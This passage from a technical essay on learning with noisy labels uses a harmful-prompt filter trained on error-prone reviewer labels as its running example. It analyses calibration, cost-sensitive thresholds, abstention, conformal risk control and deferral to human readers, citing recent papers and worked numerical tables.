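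Instead of collecting repeated labels, *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) uses the labels of an item's two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three items have the same clean label. Liu and colleagues report that this assumption held for more than 99% of items when the features came from a model trained on clean labels, but for only about 80% when the model was trained on noisy ones. The assumption is risky for disguised prompts, which are written to resemble harmless ones.

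Features can also stand in for the missing labels if they are independent of one another given the clean label. Liu and colleagues tested this on small photographs with 30% of the labels moved to a neighbouring class. The average error in the estimated flip probabilities was 14.5 points with features learned from noisy labels and 3.7 points with features designed to be independent.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

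All these results depend on independent mistakes. If a disguise fools one reviewer, it will probably fool the next one too, and disagreement then understates the noise. Let r be the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes. Under symmetric noise, the disagreement rate is

2ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − r)

The table shows what happens if the true flip rate is 0.2 and the company assumes independence.

| Correlation of mistakes | Disagreement | Estimated flip rate | Threshold obtained when aiming for 0.1 | when aiming for 0.9 |
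|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.09 | none: it reads every prompt | none: it blocks no prompt |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | none: it reads every prompt | none: it blocks no prompt |

Even a correlation of 0.25 between the two reviewers' errors makes the labels look much more accurate than they are. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer always gives the same label as the first, so the labels look perfect.

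Medical statisticians have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the tests' errors are often not independent, because different tests measure the same biomarker or because all of them are worse at detecting mild cases. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that tests look more accurate than they are when their errors are generally positively correlated. That study found no convincing sign of correlated errors between its laboratory methods, so independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption.

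Testing whether reviewers make mistakes independently requires more than three reviewers. Three reviewers with different flip rates produce eight possible patterns of labels, and so seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, two flip rates for each reviewer and the share of harmful prompts, so no data are left to test independence. A fourth reviewer makes a test possible, but the company then has to decide which reviewers might share mistakes, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that this choice matters for the estimates.

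The obvious way to get extra labels cheaply is to ask more models. Liu and colleagues warn that such labels are likely to become dependent as their number grows, because the models are trained similarly. We would have to measure how strongly the mistakes of real AI supervisors are correlated, but the table suggests that even a moderate correlation would spoil the method. A few hundred clean labels seem better value than many extra labels from similar models.

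### A calibrated reference model

Another possible source of evidence is a second model that is weaker but better calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to correct a stronger, overconfident one without ground-truth labels.

In their example, two models estimate the probability that an investment doubles in value. The strong model gives 10% for half of the cases (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B), which implies an overall rate of 40%. The reference always gives 50% and is calibrated, so the overall rate is 50%. Kong and colleagues call two models **mutually calibrated** if at least one possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. No pattern does so here, because the overall rate can't be both 40% and 50%.

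An arbitrageur can profit from the contradiction. Imagine one bettor who trusts the reference and another who trusts the strong model. The arbitrageur offers each of them bets that are slightly favourable by that bettor's own probabilities, where ε is a small sweetener:

| | Arbitrageur's result if the value doubles | if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with the reference's bettor | −(0.5 + ε) | +0.5 |
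| Bet with the strong model's bettor, group A | +0.9 | −(0.1 + ε) |
| Bet with the strong model's bettor, group B | +0.3 | −(0.7 + ε) |

Adding the two bets gives 0.4 − ε in group A and −0.2 − ε in group B, whether or not the value doubles. The average is 0.1 − ε, a sure profit for small ε.

The correction first finds every set of probabilities for the strong model's groups that is compatible with the reference, which here means every pair that averages 50%. It then moves the strong model's probabilities to the nearest such pair. With squared error as the distance, 10% and 70% become 20% and 80%. This lowers the mean squared error by 0.01 for any true probabilities that average 50%. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated.

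Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of 8-billion-parameter language models, using the version trained to follow instructions as the strong model and the base version, before that training, as the reference. They report that the method cut calibration error by more than 40%. The table gives the error in percentage points and includes temperature scaling, a standard method that uses correct labels, for comparison.

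| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Corrected with the reference | Corrected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 13.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 21.0 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 16.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

These are large improvements for a method that uses no labels, but they don't contradict the impossibility results, because the missing information comes from the assumption that the reference is calibrated. In the investment example, the correction helps if the true overall rate is above 45% and does harm if it is below. Kong and colleagues prove that, in general, the guaranteed gain shrinks with the square root of the reference's calibration error. They suggest using prior knowledge or a small labelled set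 to choose the reference, so in practice the method may still need some clean labels.

The guarantee also covers only average error, so the correction can make decisions at a particular threshold worse. Suppose the true probabilities in the example are 10% and 90%. The correction moves group A from 10%, which was right, to 20%, so a company with a threshold of 15% now makes the wrong decision on half of its cases. A reference that always gives the base rate adds only the class balance, which Bakshi and Maity showed usually isn't enough to find even the threshold at one half. A more varied reference adds more information, but the company would also need it to be calibrated to the clean labels, because a model calibrated to the reviewer's labels would only reproduce the noise.

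### Agreement between a model's own answers

Zollo and colleagues calibrate reasoning models without a reference model. They have each model answer every question twice and record whether the answers agree. They then use these records instead of clean labels to fit an isotonic regression that converts an existing confidence score into the probability of agreement. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

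The tests covered nine models on mathematics and question-answering tasks, 36 combinations in all. Recalibrating token probabilities in this way reduced the average calibration error from 19.7 to 6.9 points, close to the 5.1 points achieved with correct labels. The remaining error was larger for question answering (9.4 points) than for mathematics (4.5).

The method estimates self-consistency, the chance that another answer from the same model would agree with this one. The theoretical guarantee covers only this quantity, and measuring how far it is from correctness requires correct labels. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would get a confidence of about 95% on that question. This is the same problem as two reviewers sharing mistakes, except that one model gives both answers. The mapping can also fail to transfer between datasets. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it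 on one mathematics dataset and tested it on another, recalibrated token probabilities had an average error of 14.0 points, compared with 10.1 for the raw ones.

The two label-free methods rely on different assumptions, and the evidence for each is specific to its setting. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for their reasoning models, which is a reason not to use Kong and colleagues' choice of reference for such models. Both methods did well on questions with definite answers, but neither was tested on prompts written to mislead the labeller.

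### Acting on an interval

Sometimes further evidence only narrows the range of possible clean posteriors. Under symmetric noise, as shown earlier, η lies between η̄ and 1 when η̄ is above one half, and a cap on the flip rate can lower the upper end. A second reviewer gives a second interval for the same η, which must lie in both. If both reviewers' flip rates are capped at 0.2, a noisy posterior of 0.7 for one reviewer puts η between 0.70 and 0.83, and a noisy posterior of 0.8 for the other puts it between 0.80 and 1. Together they place η between 0.80 and 0.83, which is enough to tell that it meets a blocking threshold of 0.8.

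Manski calls the overlap of the two intervals an intersection bound. It uses each reviewer's labels separately, so it remains valid when the reviewers make the same mistakes. If the intervals don't overlap, either the cap or the symmetry assumption is wrong.

If the interval still contains the threshold, the company needs a rule for choosing whether to read the prompt. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses this problem for a doctor who knows only a range for the probability of illness. Regret is the loss compared with the best choice under the true probability. Suppose the loss from leaving a harmful prompt unread is 1 and the loss from reading any prompt is t. Then leaving a prompt unread when η is above t has a regret of η − t, and reading it when η is below t has a regret of t − η. The company minimizes its maximum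 regret by reading the prompt if the midpoint of the interval is above t.

With no cap on the flip rate, a prompt with η̄ below one half has an interval from 0 to η̄, with midpoint η̄/2. Under the minimax-regret rule, a company with a threshold of 0.10 should therefore read prompts with η̄ above 0.20. If it wanted to minimise its worst-case loss instead, it would read every prompt with η̄ above 0.10, because the worst case is always the upper end of the interval. The minimax-regret rule saves a lot of reading if many prompts have η̄ between 0.10 and 0.20, though some of those prompts may be worth reading.

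A single clean label can help the company, but at low thresholds it is worse than no label if the company takes it at face value. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) considers a decision-maker who knows nothing about the probability except one true outcome, and who acts as if that outcome were certain. At a threshold of one half, the maximum regret is 1/16, compared with 1/2 for always making the same choice. At a threshold of 0.10, it is about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for always reading.

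The company can reduce its maximum regret further by reading only a random share of the doubtful prompts. If η lies between a and b, with t in between, the best share to read is

(b − t) / (b − a)

For prompts with η̄ = 0.3 and no cap, the interval runs from 0 to 0.3, and the company should read two thirds of them, chosen at random. The maximum regret is then 0.067 per prompt, compared with 0.1 for reading them all and 0.2 for reading none. The prompts it reads are also a random sample of the doubtful group, so the readers' judgements, if correct, provide the clean labels needed to narrow the interval.

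## Unequal costs, abstention and target error rates

So far the company has simply wanted a person to read every prompt with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. A threshold like that normally comes from what mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, where someone reads a harmless prompt, and M the cost of a miss, where a harmful prompt goes unread. Sending a prompt to a reader has an expected cost of (1 − η)F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of ηM. Reading is cheaper when

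η > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. Researchers usually cite a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan for this way of turning costs into decisions. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1. If both mistakes are equally bad, t is ½, which is the only threshold that symmetric noise doesn't change.

### Ignoring the noise when costs are unequal

As the running example showed, a flip rate of 20% makes an uncorrected cut at 0.10 send every prompt to a reader. Lower flip rates do less obvious damage. Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, give the threshold on η that results from cutting η̄ at t:

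(t − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

We can turn this threshold back into costs, which shows what the company is doing without knowing it:

| Flip rate | Correct cut-off on η̄ for t = 0.1 | Threshold on η from cutting η̄ at 0.1 | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.056 | 17 |
| 0.08 | 0.164 | 0.024 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | none: it reads every prompt | no limit |

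Thresholds above one half move up instead. Suppose a company wants to block a prompt only when η exceeds 0.9, because a wrongful block is nine times as bad as a missed one. If 5% of labels are flipped, it will block only when η exceeds 0.944. So under symmetric flips, the uncorrected cut-off always shifts towards avoiding the worse mistake. This is the cautious direction, but a filter so cautious that it sends everything to a person is of little use.

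Tripathi and Hemachandra illustrate the problem with an example in which 20% of items are positive, t is 0.25 and the flip rate is 0.3. The distribution they describe separates the classes completely, so η is 0 or 1 and the noisy posteriors are 0.3 and 0.7. Both are above 0.25, so a classifier that minimises the cost on noisy labels calls every item positive. A cut at one half would make no mistakes. (They say that η is 0.2 for every item, which doesn't match their distribution, but the classifier would call every item positive in that case too.)

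Unequal flip rates can raise the threshold on η, so that more harmful prompts are missed. Cutting η̄ at t is equivalent to cutting η at (t − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is above t whenever t is above ρ₋/(ρ₊ + ρ₋), the one threshold that unequal rates don't change. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. A company that cuts η̄ at 0.10 then reads only prompts with η above 0.23, as if a miss were 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine times. For a prompt with η = 0.2, the expected loss from leaving it unread equals 1.8 false alarms, compared with 0.8 for reading it. Disguised prompts probably have similarly unequal flip rates.

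### Moving the problem back to one half

Using a threshold of one half requires no knowledge of a symmetric flip rate, so perhaps the company can change its data until one half is the right threshold. For clean labels, Elkan's paper shows that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) moves the right threshold from t to one half. For t = 0.1, the company would keep one negative example in nine.

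Tripathi and Hemachandra apply this recipe to noisy labels. They remove some of the examples labelled negative, estimate the posterior from the rest and threshold it at one half. They see the main advantage as not needing to know the flip rate.

Unfortunately the scheme doesn't escape the theorem. If the company keeps a fraction r of the "harmless" marks, the posterior in the thinned data is

η̄ / (η̄ + r(1 − η̄))

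This exceeds one half exactly when η̄ exceeds r/(1 + r), which equals t when r = t/(1 − t). After the extra work, the company therefore still cuts η̄ at 0.10, as it did at the start.

The theorem about one half no longer applies because thinning makes the flips asymmetric. With a flip rate of 0.2, the reviewer marks 720 of 900 certainly harmless prompts "harmless" and 180 "harmful". Keeping one "harmless" mark in nine leaves 80 correct marks and 180 wrong ones, so 69% of the remaining labels on these prompts are wrong. For 900 certainly harmful prompts, the same step leaves 720 correct marks and 20 wrong ones, so about 3% are wrong. The scheme would work if the company thinned out the truly harmless prompts before the reviewer labelled them, but that would require clean labels. The company could also move the cut to 0.26 by keeping 35% of the "harmless" marks instead of 11%, but it needs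 the flip rate to calculate the 35%.

Tripathi and Hemachandra concede that their scheme amounts to applying the original threshold to the noisy posterior. Based on their experiments, they still believe it gives the right answer when the posterior estimate comes from a restricted family of models, but one of those experiments suggests otherwise. On a medical dataset with nearly balanced classes and t = 0.25, the plain version of the scheme had an accuracy of 68% with 20% of the labels flipped, 55% with 30% and 51% with 40%. Calling every item positive would also give 51%. In theory, the scheme does call every item positive once the flip rate passes 0.25, because every noisy posterior is then above the threshold.

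A version with an extra tuning parameter did much better, with accuracies of 91%, 88% and 61%. For flip rates up to 30%, the tuned setting was equivalent to moving the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.40, which happens to be the correct cut-off for t = 0.25 when 30% of labels are flipped. So the improvement came from moving the cut-off, not from the reweighting. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a good score doesn't show that the method found the right cut-off for unequal costs.

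The same paper states a theorem that linear classifiers trained with a cost-weighted squared loss are immune to symmetric noise at any threshold. This can't be true in general. Suppose the features carry no information, 20% of items are positive, the threshold t is 0.25 and the flip rate is 0.3. The best linear classifier is a constant. Trained on clean labels, it classifies everything as negative, because 20% is below 25%. With noisy labels, 38% of the labels are positive, so it classifies everything as positive.

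### Declining to answer

A classifier may also decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to 1970, when C. K. Chow and Martin Hellman each published on it. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and declining c. The more likely answer is wrong with probability 1 − max(η, 1 − η), so answering is worthwhile when

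max(η, 1 − η) ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. The cost c of abstaining must be below one half. Otherwise the classifier would never abstain, since even a random guess is wrong only half the time.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2021) shows that Chow's rule consists of two cost-sensitive thresholds, c and 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the rule outputs "harmful" when η is above 0.9 and "harmless" when η is below 0.1, and otherwise abstains. The paper's method trains a classifier for each threshold and abstains when the two disagree. It does not estimate η, because Chow's rule gives the same output whether η is 0.92 or 0.97. This avoids errors from estimating η but not from label noise, because a classifier trained on noisy labels learns where η̄, rather than η, crosses the threshold.

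With a flip rate of 0.2, the correct cut-offs on η̄ are 0.26 and 0.74. A company that keeps 0.1 and 0.9 never gets an answer, because η̄ stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows how sure the classifier must really be before it answers, if nobody corrects for the noise:

| Cost of declining | No noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | never answers | never answers |
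| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | never answers |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Once the flip rate exceeds the cost of declining, c, the classifier declines every prompt. Declining a prompt that deserved an answer adds at most c to the loss. At lower flip rates, any answer the classifier gives is at least as reliable as its noisy confidence, because symmetric noise only moves confidence towards one half.

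An early experiment in *Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive Linear Programming* (Shah and Manwani, 2019) shows this pattern. Shah and Manwani trained classifiers with a reject option on small standard datasets after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. At 10%, their method's total cost barely rose. With more noise, when the cost of declining was low, the classifier declined on a wider band of items, and the cost of declining came to dominate the total. When the cost of declining was high, the method stayed robust, as we would expect from the table, because a high c puts both thresholds near one half.

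Charoenphakdee and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels and varied the cost of declining from 0.1 to 0.4. Their method did best in most cases when trained with a sigmoid loss, but some of the methods they tested did worse than declining on every item. A model that had learned η̄ exactly couldn't have done that under symmetric flips. The cause was probably overconfidence, which they observed in one of the competing methods on clean labels. So in practice, whether the error is in the cautious direction depends on the model's probabilities matching the noisy label frequencies as well as on the noise being symmetric.

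Asymmetric flips remove the protection even for a perfect learner. If a reviewer misses 60% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, the rule "answer 'harmless' when η̄, the probability that the reviewer flags the prompt, is below 0.1" lets through prompts with up to a 23% chance of being harmful. If a disguise fools the reviewer nine times in ten, a prompt that is certainly harmful has η̄ = 0.1, and the classifier assigns a 90% probability to its being harmless.

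Hendrickx and colleagues also describe novelty rejection, which doesn't have this problem. The system declines to classify an item because it looks unlike the training data, not because the classes overlap. If the system judges this from the features alone, wrong labels don't affect it. It could catch a disguise that nobody has tried before, but not one that is already common in the training data and labeled "harmless".

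### Answering a fixed share of prompts

Many systems decline to answer some prompts without assigning a penalty to declining. They answer the prompts they are most confident about and measure **coverage**, the share of prompts they answer, and **selective risk**, the error rate on those prompts. A company can set a target for either, and label noise affects the two choices quite differently.

If the company fixes coverage and only passes prompts as harmless, it can select those with the lowest η̄. Order-preserving noise does not change which prompts it selects, as with the daily reading quota earlier.

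The selection can go wrong when the system gives both kinds of answer, because it must then compare confidence in "harmful" with confidence in "harmless". Suppose the reviewer catches every harmful prompt but flags 20% of harmless ones, so that η̄ = 0.2 + 0.8η:

| | Noisy posterior | Clean posterior | Noisy confidence | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, answered "harmful" | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
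| Prompt B, answered "harmless" | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0.875 |

The noise has kept A above B in the ranking by η, but it has reversed which answer appears more reliable. If half of all prompts are like A and half are like B, a company that settles half of its prompts automatically will choose those like A and get 31% of them wrong. Its error rate would have been 12.5% if it had chosen those like B.

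A single symmetric flip rate can't change how prompts rank by confidence, since it shrinks every distance from one half by the same factor. Symmetric rates that vary between prompts can change this ranking, even when they preserve the order of η. If one prompt has η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, and another has η = 0.2 and no noise, their noisy confidences are 0.74 and 0.80, while their true confidences are 0.90 and 0.80.

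When coverage is fixed, the system can't respond to noise by answering fewer prompts, so picking the wrong ones can only raise the error rate. The company can avoid the comparison by setting separate quotas for passing and blocking, which makes each selection safe, but it can't determine how large each quota should be from the noisy labels alone. If it knows the flip rates, it can instead convert η̄ back to η.

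### Aiming for a target error rate

The company may instead set a target error rate and answer as many prompts as it can. It tries different confidence cut-offs on a calibration set, a sample of labelled items that it didn't train on, and picks the cut-off that lets it answer the most items while keeping the measured error rate below the target.

If the calibration labels are noisy, the measured error rate is wrong. With one constant flip rate, the earlier formula for a classifier's overall error rate also holds for the answered items alone:

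measured risk = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true risk

With ρ = 0.1, a true error rate of 1% is measured as 10.8% against the noisy labels. Even a system that makes no mistakes can't meet a 5% target on these labels, and answering fewer prompts doesn't help, because some of the easiest prompts have flipped labels too.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) in effect tested this formula in *SCOPE*. They used language models as judges that pick the better of two chatbot responses and decline when unsure. They aimed for an error rate of 10%, flipped some of the calibration labels at random and measured the true error rate on clean labels. The table gives the range of measured rates over four judges and three benchmarks, next to the rate the formula predicts.

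| Calibration labels flipped | Predicted true risk | Observed true risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.8% to 10.0% | 25% to 98% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.6% to 5.6% | 6% to 82% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.3% to 2.2% | 1% to 20% |
| 20% | target unreachable | 0% to 0.4% | 0% to 0.4% |

The fit is very good. The small coverage that remains at 10% comes from how SCOPE chooses its cut-off. It keeps a running balance, adding 0.1 for each accepted judgment that matches its label and subtracting 0.9 for each mismatch. The balance must reach at least 1. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect judge gains 0.09 and loses 0.09 per item on average, so it reaches the required balance only by chance.

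Other recent experiments also found that noisy labels increase abstention. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), a small language model answered science questions with a target error rate of 10%. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels cut coverage from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 8.5%. With clean labels, the method exceeded its target in 11% of trials, more than the 5% it is supposed to allow, but with 5% of labels flipped it never did. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters the claims that models make about images, reports that abstention rose from 25% to 77% as the share of randomly flipped labels rose to 15%, while the true risk stayed below the target.

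Badshah and colleagues call this the desirable way to fail, and under random flips that seems right. The same is true if the flip rate varies between items, provided that the flips are symmetric and each accepted answer is more likely right than wrong. But a filter that settles 1% of its cases is not very useful, so the company will be tempted to correct for the noise. With a known flip rate of 5%, it would aim for a measured error rate of 14% to get a true one of 10%. If it believes that the flip rate is 10% when it is really 5%, it will aim for 18% and get a true error rate of 14.4%. A corrected filter can therefore be too lenient or too cautious, whereas an uncorrected one errs only on the side of caution.

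### When the labels err in one direction

For a target error rate, what matters is how the noise affects right and wrong answers. Let a be the share of right answers that the labels mark as wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that they mark as right. Then

measured risk = a + (1 − a − b) × true risk

The table shows the true error rate behind a measured one of 10%:

| Right answers marked wrong (a) | Wrong answers marked right (b) | True risk |
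|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 0 | 5.3% |
| 0 | 30% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 60% | 23% |
| 1% | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, every answer is wrong and the labels fail to show it nine times out of ten.

Automatic grading of factual questions tends to err on the cautious side. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, graded a language model's short answers by exact matching against a list of accepted ones. A person then reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. Forty responses that the matching had marked wrong were actually right, and all 64 that it had marked right were right. (The sample was not random, so these counts don't give error rates for the whole test.)

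Terven and colleagues' scoring rule is another form of Chow's rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and declining scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above 0.85. If the matching marks 10% of right answers as wrong, an answer that appears 85% likely to be right is actually about 94% likely, and the model declines too often. On one of their two datasets, their best method scored −0.012 on average, worse than never answering. Applying the reviewed labels raised this to −0.004, so grading errors caused some of the apparent failure.

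The company's position is worse. When its system passes a harmful prompt as harmless, the reviewer marks that wrong answer as right whenever the disguise works. Here b is the reviewer's miss rate on the harmful prompts that the system passed. It is probably higher than the reviewer's overall miss rate, because the system learned from the same reviewer and will tend to pass whatever the reviewer passes. If the system perfectly imitated a fixed reviewer, every answer would match its label, and the measured error rate would be zero no matter how often both were wrong.

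Papers on conformal prediction disagree in a similar way. A conformal method outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, and with two classes, a set with both labels amounts to declining to answer. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) argued that uncorrected methods still include the correct label often enough unless someone designs the noise adversarially, so correction is mostly unnecessary. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) showed that the sets can include the correct label more or less often than intended, depending on the noise. These positions are closer than they look, because Einbinder and colleagues make an exception for adversarial noise, which fairly describes what people who disguise harmful prompts are trying to produce.

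*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a modified loss that corrects a conformal method for label noise. It removes the gap between the intended and actual error rates, but only if the noise is uniform and its rate is known.

### What recent guarantees assume about their labels

Several methods from 2026 guarantee a target error rate. The one by Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, is typical:

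1. Give each answer in the calibration set an uncertainty score and a label, right or wrong.
2. For each candidate cut-off, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them, and compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
3. Use the loosest cut-off whose limit is below the target, or report that the target is unattainable.

Suppose 35 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, a rate of 7%. For a single cut-off, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 9.2%, so the cut-off meets a 10% target. The paper also offers a simpler formula, which gives a limit of 12.5%, and by that formula the same cut-off fails. Testing many cut-offs requires a stricter confidence level for each.

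The confidence limit accounts only for sampling error. It assumes the labels are correct, so the guarantee applies only to the error rate measured against those labels. In their tests on open-ended questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to a reference answer reached 0.6. A fluent wrong answer could pass that test, and the guarantee would not account for the error.

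The other methods make the same assumption in different ways. Badshah and colleagues assume ground-truth labels and use human preferences for them. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a proof checker to decide which answers to accept, requires correctness labels for a random calibration sample. It does not count a failed proof as evidence that an answer is wrong, which is sensible because doing so would introduce a one-sided labelling error. *Trust Functions* applies the idea to weak supervision. It uses a small clean set to choose which of the weak supervisor's labels the student should train on, and limits the share of wrong labels among them. *IntroConformal* warns that systematic annotation bias, unlike random flips, could make its cut-off too permissive.

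All of these methods also assume that future items resemble the calibration set. Salem and colleagues tested what happens when hard questions rise from a third to half of the total after calibration. Even with correct labels, a single cut-off then exceeded its 10% target in 47% of trials for one model, while separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions never exceeded it. A company is likely to face the same kind of shift if its attackers keep inventing new disguises.

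Collecting clean calibration labels seems to take little effort compared with estimating the noise. Badshah and colleagues also varied the size of their calibration set, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, 50 clean labels gave higher coverage than 1,000 labels with 5% flipped. The average error rate stayed below the target in every case. These are averages over many random draws, and a single cut-off chosen from 50 labels can easily miss the target. Coverage with 200 clean labels was close to coverage with 1,000.

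## Deferring to a human

So far, the penalty for declining to answer has been a fixed number. In the running example, though, a person reads each declined prompt, and that person also makes mistakes. **Learning to defer** accounts for those mistakes by passing a prompt on when the person is more likely than the model to be right. The reviewer is still whoever made the training labels. The reader is the person who receives the deferred prompts, and much depends on whether the reader is also the reviewer.

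### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case where all mistakes count equally:

defer when P(the reader is right | x) ≥ max(η, 1 − η)

The right-hand side is the model's chance of being correct if it gives the more likely answer. If we replace the left-hand side with a constant, 1 − c, we get Chow's rule for abstaining.

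The two rules can disagree in either direction. If declining costs 0.2, Chow's rule declines a prompt with η = 0.3, on which the model is right 70% of the time. The deferral rule keeps that prompt if the reader would be right only 65% of the time. On a prompt with η = 0.05, Chow's rule answers, but the deferral rule passes it on if the reader can see the account's history and is right 99% of the time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also argues that uncertainty about the label is a reason to defer only when it gives the expert an advantage over the model.

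The model should defer to the reader only when the reader's accuracy exceeds the model's by at least c, the penalty for asking. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose accuracy changes over time.

Mozannar and Sontag learn the rule from examples that each contain an item, its correct label and the expert's answer. The company has no correct labels, so it has to measure both the model and the reader against the reviewer's labels.

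### What symmetric noise preserves

Suppose there are two classes, the reviewer's flips on each prompt are symmetric with rate ρ(x) below one half, and they are independent of the reader's answer. As with the error rates earlier, anyone who is right with probability a matches the noisy label with probability

ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))a

This holds for the reader and for the model, so noise pulls both measured accuracies towards one half by the same factor. Subtracting one from the other gives

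measured advantage of the reader = (1 − 2ρ(x)) × true advantage

The sign doesn't change, so if deferral is free the company can apply the rule to noisy labels without knowing the flip rate. With ρ = 0.2, a reader who is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and a model that is right 83% of the time scores 69.8%. The reader still wins. (With more than two classes, the same argument works if the wrong labels are spread evenly.)

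The threshold for deferring to a human reader is again one half. When the model and the reader agree, it makes no difference who decides. When they disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is right, so deferring improves accuracy if the reader is right in more than half of the disagreements.

A price for deferral moves that threshold. The reader's true advantage must be at least c, so the right margin on the noisy accuracies is (1 − 2ρ(x))c, which the noisy labels don't identify. For c = 0.05:

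| Flip rate | Correct margin on noisy accuracies | True advantage required if the company keeps 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

In the example above, the reader's true advantage is 7 points, which exceeds the 5-point threshold for deferring. The measured advantage is only 4.2 points, so an uncorrected system keeps the prompt. Symmetric noise makes this system defer too rarely, whereas it made the abstaining classifier decline too often. This is because noise shrinks both measured accuracy and measured advantage, and Chow's rule declines when accuracy is below a threshold, while this rule defers when the advantage is above a threshold.

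Similar problems arise when one kind of error is worse than the other, even if deferring has no penalty. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the model would pass a prompt as harmless. Deferring is then worthwhile when at least 10% of the reader's "harmful" marks on such prompts are right. This is a threshold of 0.10 on a clean probability, so it has all the problems described earlier.

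A company might avoid setting a price by deferring a fixed number of prompts a day, starting with those where the reader's measured advantage is largest. This picks the right prompts if the flip rate is constant, but may not if the rate varies. For example, a true advantage of 20 points shrinks to 4 at a flip rate of 0.4, while one of 10 points shrinks only to 9 at a rate of 0.05, so the company would defer the second prompt first.

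Flip rates that vary across prompts can reverse the free rule if the system is too crude to tell those prompts apart. Suppose the reader is 20 points better than the system on half of a group, where the flip rate is 0.4, and 10 points worse on the other half, where it is 0.05. The reader is 5 points better on average, but scores 2.5 points worse against the noisy labels.

### When the reviewer misses what the reader catches

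Unequal flip rates can reverse the free rule on a single prompt. Consider a text on which the model's best answer is "harmless". Let u be the chance that the reader flags it and is right, and v the chance that the reader flags it and is wrong. Deferring changes the outcome only in these two cases, so the reader's true advantage is u − v. If the reviewer's flips depend only on the clean label, the measured advantage is

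(1 − 2ρ₊)u − (1 − 2ρ₋)v

If u = 10% and v = 5%, the reader is actually 5 points better than the model. With the reviewer who misses 30% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones, the measured advantage is 0.4 × 10 − 0.9 × 5, or −0.5 points, so the system keeps the prompt.

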